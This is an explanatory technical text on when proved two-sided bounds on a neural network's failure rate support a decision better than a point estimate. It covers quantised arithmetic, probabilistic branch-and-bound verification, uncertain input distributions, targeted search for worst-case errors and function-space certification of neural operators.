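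Many networks use numbers with fewer than 32 bits to save time and memory. Manino and colleagues mention 16-bit and 8-bit formats designed for this purpose. Murray's method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic, because its worst-case errors became too large. GPUPoly also verified nothing at that precision. Hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the products in 32-bit arithmetic, and Murray suggests that modelling this behaviour could make useful certificates possible.

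Fixed-point networks avoid part of the problem. They store numbers as integers with a fixed scale, so addition is exact unless the result overflows, and the order of summation doesn't matter. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that each bit of a fixed-point sum depends only on the corresponding input bits and a carry. Floating-point addition must first align the two numbers, which makes it harder to analyse.

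A verifier can also represent the integer calculation exactly. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas) translates this calculation bit for bit into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. The proof then applies to the same arithmetic the processor performs, provided the solver's own calculations are reliable.

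## When do two-sided bounds support a decision better than a point estimate?

Two-sided bounds help most when a decision depends on a fixed limit and both bounds lie on the same side of it. A point estimate is often more useful when the bounds are so loose that the limit falls between them, or when average performance matters more than the worst case.

### The threshold rule

Suppose an operator may use a network only if it fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs. With a proved lower and upper bound on the failure rate, the rule is:

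- **Accept** if the upper bound is below the limit.
- **Reject** if the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Otherwise**, refine the bounds or fall back on a safer option, such as a human operator.

Tests suggest a failure rate of 0.8 per cent. This estimate is consistent with both of the first two rows of the table, which lead to different decisions.

| Lower bound | Upper bound | Decision at a limit of 1% |
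|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.9% | accept |
| 0.3% | 2.5% | undecided |
| 1.2% | 4.0% | reject |
| 0.99% | 1.01% | undecided |

The position of the bounds matters more than the gap between them. The third pair is much wider than the fourth, but only the third settles the decision.

Each verdict uses only one of the two bounds, but both are useful because nobody knows in advance which verdict is coming. An upper bound of 4 per cent could mean that the network is bad or that the bound is loose. If the lower bound is 1.2 per cent, refining the bounds cannot lead to acceptance, so the operator should repair the network instead.

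For sets, the inner and outer approximations swap roles when the requirement is to reach a state rather than avoid one. Goubault and Putot illustrate this with the product of a disturbance in [3, 5] and a control in [1, 3]. If the control can respond to the disturbance, it can always bring the product to any chosen value from 5 to 9. Their method proves this for 8 and rules it out for values outside [4, 12]. An engineer who needs a guaranteed output of 8 can therefore accept the system, and one who needs 13 must reject it. For an output of 10, the bounds don't settle the question, although the true answer is no.

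### What 300 successful trials show

Estimating a failure rate by running the network on random inputs takes much less computation than proving bounds on it. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this is 0.049, so a network with a failure rate above 1 per cent would pass all 300 trials less than 5 per cent of the time. If the network passes all 300, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

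If some trials fail, the tester needs to run more trials. Eight failures in 1,000 trials give an estimate of 0.8 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.57 per cent. Eighty failures in 10,000 trials give the same estimate with an interval from 0.64 to 0.995 per cent, which is just narrow enough to accept the network.

The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the network or on how many inputs it has, and the tester doesn't need to see the weights. But the guarantee is weaker than a proof, because the procedure can give a wrong interval up to 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee also holds only for the input distribution used in the trials, so a test on daytime photographs gives no guarantee for photographs taken at night.

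Proving that a property holds for every input in a box doesn't require a distribution over inputs, but proving a bound on a failure rate does, because the rate depends on how often each input occurs.

### Proved bounds on a failure rate

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, prove lower and upper bounds on such probabilities. Their method splits the input box, as ordinary branch and bound does, but adds up probabilities instead of searching for a minimum. For a failure rate, it works as follows:

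1. Start with the whole input box and the bounds 0 and 1.
2. Choose the undecided boxes with the largest probability, and use CROWN to bound the network's output on each.
3. If every input in a box violates the property, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every input satisfies it, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
4. Split the remaining boxes and repeat.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds always equals the total probability of the undecided boxes. The method can therefore leave a difficult region unresolved if that region is improbable enough, whereas a worst-case proof has to cover every region.

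Boetius and colleagues tested the method on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with uniformly distributed inputs. The table shows how often three of the networks violate a safety property. The last two columns come from an exact method and from a statistical method that gives only an upper bound.

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate | Upper bound, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
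| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 3.61% |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 0.73% |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 4.52% |

With a limit of 1 per cent, the bounds are too wide after ten seconds to accept or reject any network. After a minute we can reject N₅,₈, and after an hour we can also reject N₄,₃ and accept N₄,₉. The exact method took between four and a half and twelve and a half hours, so stopping as soon as both bounds are on the same side of the limit saves time.

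The statistical method was faster for N₄,₉. After 20 seconds, its upper bound was low enough to accept the network. It gave only an upper bound, so it could not justify rejecting the other two networks, but a two-sided confidence interval could have. With these exact rates, 10,000 random inputs would very probably have led to the same three decisions, though the longer calculation removes the remaining chance of a sampling error.

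If the true rate equals the limit exactly, refinement may never end. Boetius and colleagues exclude this case from their proof that the method always produces an answer, and note that shifting the limit slightly can avoid it. Their method also doesn't yet account for rounding errors in the probabilities.

Interval arithmetic can combine proved bounds on several probabilities. One common fairness rule requires the rate of favourable decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged one. Björklund and colleagues report average bounds on the probability of a high-income prediction of 0.511 to 0.532 for women and 0.669 to 0.685 for men. If these bounds belonged to a single network, the ratio would lie between 0.511/0.685 = 0.746 and 0.532/0.669 = 0.795, and the network would fail this rule.

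The number of inputs limits the method more than the number of neurons does. On a fairness problem based on US census data, the method took Boetius and colleagues less than 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but more than an hour for eight. With four variables, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones, although the larger networks were no better at the task and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

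Splitting neurons could help with more inputs, but the probabilities of the resulting regions take a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (2025) splits neurons to decide whether a classifier keeps its margin with a probability of at least 0.95 when random noise changes the input. In its tests, the verdicts from both this method and that of Boetius and colleagues matched the reference answers.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to find the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and splits the input box along it. CROWN then proves whether each part is safe, so the result doesn't depend on the samples being representative. For nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the method took 47 to 386 seconds per network. The proved lower bounds on the probability of a safe output ranged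 from 0.913 to 0.985.

How useful these bounds are depends on the permitted failure rate. At 10 per cent, they are tight enough to accept all nine networks. At 1 per cent, they reject three and leave six undecided. To save time, the method stops splitting boxes whose probability is below 0.00001, but the probabilities of many such boxes add up. The smallest gap between the bounds was 0.015, which means that more than 1,500 boxes were still undecided.

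The bounds were much looser for a nine-input network that lands a rocket. Li and colleagues tested two versions of this network on two properties each and obtained gaps ranging from 0.08 to 0.65. With a gap of 0.65, the bounds cannot settle the decision for about two thirds of all possible limits.

### When the input distribution is uncertain

The assumed distribution alone can determine whether a network meets a limit on its failure rate. Suppose a verifier proves that a network works whenever a sensor error is within three standard deviations of its average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the failure rate is at most 0.27 per cent, so the network meets a limit of 1 per cent. If we know only the average and the standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound of 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so we can't tell whether the network meets the limit.

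*Probability bounds analysis* extends interval arithmetic to this kind of partial knowledge. It replaces a single distribution with a *p-box*, a pair of curves that enclose all the distributions compatible with what we know. The analysis reduces to ordinary interval arithmetic when we know only the range of each input, and it agrees with random simulation when we know every distribution and how the inputs depend on each other.

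Not knowing how variables depend on each other can matter as much as not knowing a variable's distribution. Suppose a network fails only when two sensors are faulty at the same time. One is faulty 2 to 3 per cent of the time and the other 4 to 6 per cent.

- **Independent faults:** both occur together between 0.08 and 0.18 per cent of the time, so the network passes the limit of 1 per cent.
- **Unknown dependence:** the joint rate can be anywhere from 0 to 3 per cent, because every fault in the first sensor may coincide with one in the second. The decision is open.

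In this example, accepting the network would rest on the assumption of independence. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, warn that choosing a single precise model in such cases can create false confidence. They propose a way to carry the uncertainty through the network:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and give each interval a lower and an upper probability.
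2. Describe how the inputs may depend on each other with a lower and an upper bound on their *copula*, the function that links separate distributions to a joint one.
3. For each combination of input intervals, bound the joint probability and use interval arithmetic to find the corresponding outputs.
4. Repeat this for every layer, and add up the probabilities of the outputs that certainly or possibly satisfy the property.

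The two sums are a lower and an upper bound on the probability of a safe output, valid for every distribution that fits the description. However, the calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five inputs with ten intervals each have 100,000 combinations, and every neuron in the first layer can receive that many intervals. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method.

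For networks with few inputs, the branch-and-bound methods offer a simpler partial solution. A proof that a box is safe doesn't depend on the input distribution, which only determines the box's probability. An analyst can therefore reuse the same boxes, add up their probabilities under several plausible distributions, and check whether the decision changes.

### Random testing and targeted search

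A low failure rate doesn't limit how bad the failures are. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for *neural operators*, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are functions. One of their operators predicts a fluid's pressure throughout a porous material from the material's permeability.

In their simulations, part of each network runs on optical hardware with 32 physical settings, such as the alignment of a mask. Each setting can vary within a tolerance, so the permitted devices form a 32-dimensional box. For each of 120 trained networks, they compared random devices from this box with one found by targeted search. The search methods included following the slope of the error and an evolutionary algorithm.

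| Random devices | Networks tested | Error of the searched device ÷ error of the worst random device |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 1.08–3.10 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 1.06–2.71 |
| 16,256 (same number as the search) | 24 | 1.21–2.26 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.45–2.12 |

The rows cover different sets of networks, so the ranges don't shrink steadily. In the last two rows, the researchers also chose the worst random device on one set of test inputs and measured its error on another.

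A rough calculation shows why more samples help so little. Suppose D settings each contribute an amount between −1 and 1 to the error, with all values equally likely. The worst device then exceeds the average by D. For random devices the standard deviation is √(D/3), and the largest of N random errors typically lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average. The worst excess is therefore larger than the sampled one by a factor of

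√(3D / (2 ln N)).

For 32 settings and 1,000 devices, the formula gives 2.64. A million devices would only reduce it to 1.86. Roy and colleagues offer the formula as an intuition, since real errors are not simple sums.

None of the 1,000 random devices reached the searched error, so by the same reasoning as for the 300 trials, at most 0.37 per cent of devices do, assuming that all settings within the tolerances are equally likely. Whether that is acceptable depends on the requirement. For 11 networks that model a heat exchanger, no random device had an error above 1 per cent in the average pressure, but the search found one that did. The random tests support acceptance if 99 per cent of devices must meet the 1 per cent limit, but the searched device is a counterexample if every permitted device must meet it.

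The search gives only a lower bound on the worst error. For an upper bound, Roy and colleagues used Taylor models on two of the networks, with ten inputs each:

| Width of the box, relative to the full tolerances | Taylor model bound ÷ highest error found |
|---|---|
| up to 0.5% | 1.01–1.09 |
| 1% | 2.03–2.46 |
| 100% | 600–850 million |

The search and the Taylor model together give a useful two-sided certificate on the smallest boxes. The network responds almost linearly to the settings there, so the polynomial describes it well and the remainder stays small. The remainder grows on wider boxes, and each layer can magnify it. Doubling the width from 0.5 to 1 per cent increased the excess at least elevenfold, whereas an error proportional to the square of the width would only have quadrupled. Roy and colleagues can't tell how much of the final looseness comes from the method and how much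 from real nonlinearity.

With the full tolerances, a search can therefore still prove that a design fails, but the upper bound is far too loose to prove that a design is acceptable.

### Certificates between the grid points

A computer evaluates a neural operator on a grid, and an ordinary verifier proves bounds only at the grid points. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) add a small wave to the input that is zero at all eight grid points. The wave doesn't change the values the verifier uses, but it raises the exact operator's output by 0.1 everywhere. The proof is correct for the grid, but it doesn't cover the function between the points.

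Their method extends IBP and CROWN to whole functions. It bounds the values at certain points and the slope between them, and uses integration rules with proven error limits. They applied it to a weather model with 572.5 million parameters and proved that its forecast for California on a July afternoon nowhere exceeded 47.240 °C. The interval was 0.04 °C wide, and the highest sampled value was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours on one graphics processor.

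This certificate covers one fixed input and applies to the forecast, not the actual temperature. Temperature forecasts usually miss by much more than 0.05 °C, so the sampled value would work just as well for a heat warning. Hsiang and colleagues did not certify how the forecast responds to uncertain inputs, because their bounds for that problem loosen exponentially with depth. Their proofs also don't yet account for floating-point errors.

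The lower bound was more useful in a test with a chaotic equation. A network predicted the solution in 25 short steps, and the researchers computed upper and lower bounds on the *residual*, which measures how badly the prediction violates the equation. The residual stayed below 10 for eight steps and then jumped to about 100,000, although the predicted values still looked moderate. With only an upper bound, the researchers could not have told whether the jump came from the network's prediction or from a loose bound produced by the verifier. The two bounds stayed within 15 per cent of each other, so the jump came from the prediction.

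A small residual doesn't guarantee a small error in the solution. To get from one to the other, Hsiang and colleagues multiply the residual by a constant that allows for the worst case. The results varied widely:

| Equation | Proved limit on the error | Error against a reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Helmholtz | 18.03 | 0.0007 |

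If the tolerance is 0.02, all three networks meet it, but the bounds prove this only for the first. The Helmholtz equation describes waves, and near a resonance a small disturbance can have a very large effect, so the proof has to allow for that effect even when it doesn't occur.

The Helmholtz result also comes with an interval only 0.037 wide, from about 17.99 to 18.03. This interval encloses the value of the worst-case formula, so its lower end is not a lower bound on the true error, which is more than 25,000 times smaller. A reader could easily mistake the interval for a precise two-sided certificate of that error.

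### The case for point estimates

When bounds are this loose, an estimate may be the only useful information. It can also be the right basis for a decision about costs. Suppose a company would use a network 100,000 times a year, each failure costs $50, and a reliable alternative costs $50,000 a year. The two options cost the same at a failure rate of 1 per cent. At the estimated rate of 0.8 per cent, the network would cost $40,000 a year. With bounds of 0.3 and 2.5 per cent, it would cost between $15,000 and $125,000.

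If the company has to choose now, the estimate favours the network by $10,000. The bounds show that a mistake could cost up to $75,000 if the company chooses the network and up to $35,000 if it rejects it. A company that makes many such choices can reasonably follow unbiased estimates, because the gains and losses tend to average out. One that couldn't absorb a $75,000 loss has a reason to prefer the alternative. If the alternative cost $200,000, the network would be cheaper at any failure rate below 4 per cent, and even these wide bounds would be enough to justify choosing it.

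The network that performs best on average can also differ from the one that performs best in the worst case. Roy and colleagues trained some networks with the optical settings fixed at their intended values and others on a mixture of random devices and devices found by a short search. The table gives the average errors for the porous-material problem.

| Training | Intended settings | Worst of 200 random devices | Searched device |
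|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 1.58% | 7.58% | 10.7% |
| Random and searched devices | 2.03% | 2.45% | 4.35% |

Someone who can adjust each device precisely should choose the first method, and a manufacturer who must guarantee every device within the tolerances should choose the second. The errors found by search show that a guarantee of 5 per cent is impossible for a typical network from the first group, although they are not proved upper bounds.

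Loose bounds are also poor at ranking networks, because they prove which of two networks ranks higher only if the two intervals don't overlap. Testing both networks on the same random inputs can reveal much smaller differences.

### Conditions that favour each

Two-sided bounds are the better basis for a decision when:

- A single failure would be unacceptable, or an attacker can choose the input. How rarely a bad input occurs by chance then offers little protection.
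- The limit is fixed in advance and the bounds are tight enough to fall on one side of it.
- A verifier reports a possible failure, and someone has to decide whether to repair the network or improve the proof.

A point estimate, preferably with a confidence interval, is the better basis when:

- The costs depend on average performance, and the test inputs resemble those in actual use.
- The network has too many inputs, or the input box is too wide, for informative bounds.
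- The uncertainty about the real world is much larger than the gap that a proof would close.

An estimate can also show whether a proof is worth attempting. If the true failure rate is about 0.8 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent, the proof needs an upper bound no more than 0.2 percentage points above the true rate. After an hour on the three ACAS Xu networks, the upper bounds of Boetius and colleagues were 0.14 to 0.37 points too high, so an hour might not be enough. If the estimated rate were 0.3 per cent, bounds with the same error would be low enough to accept the network.
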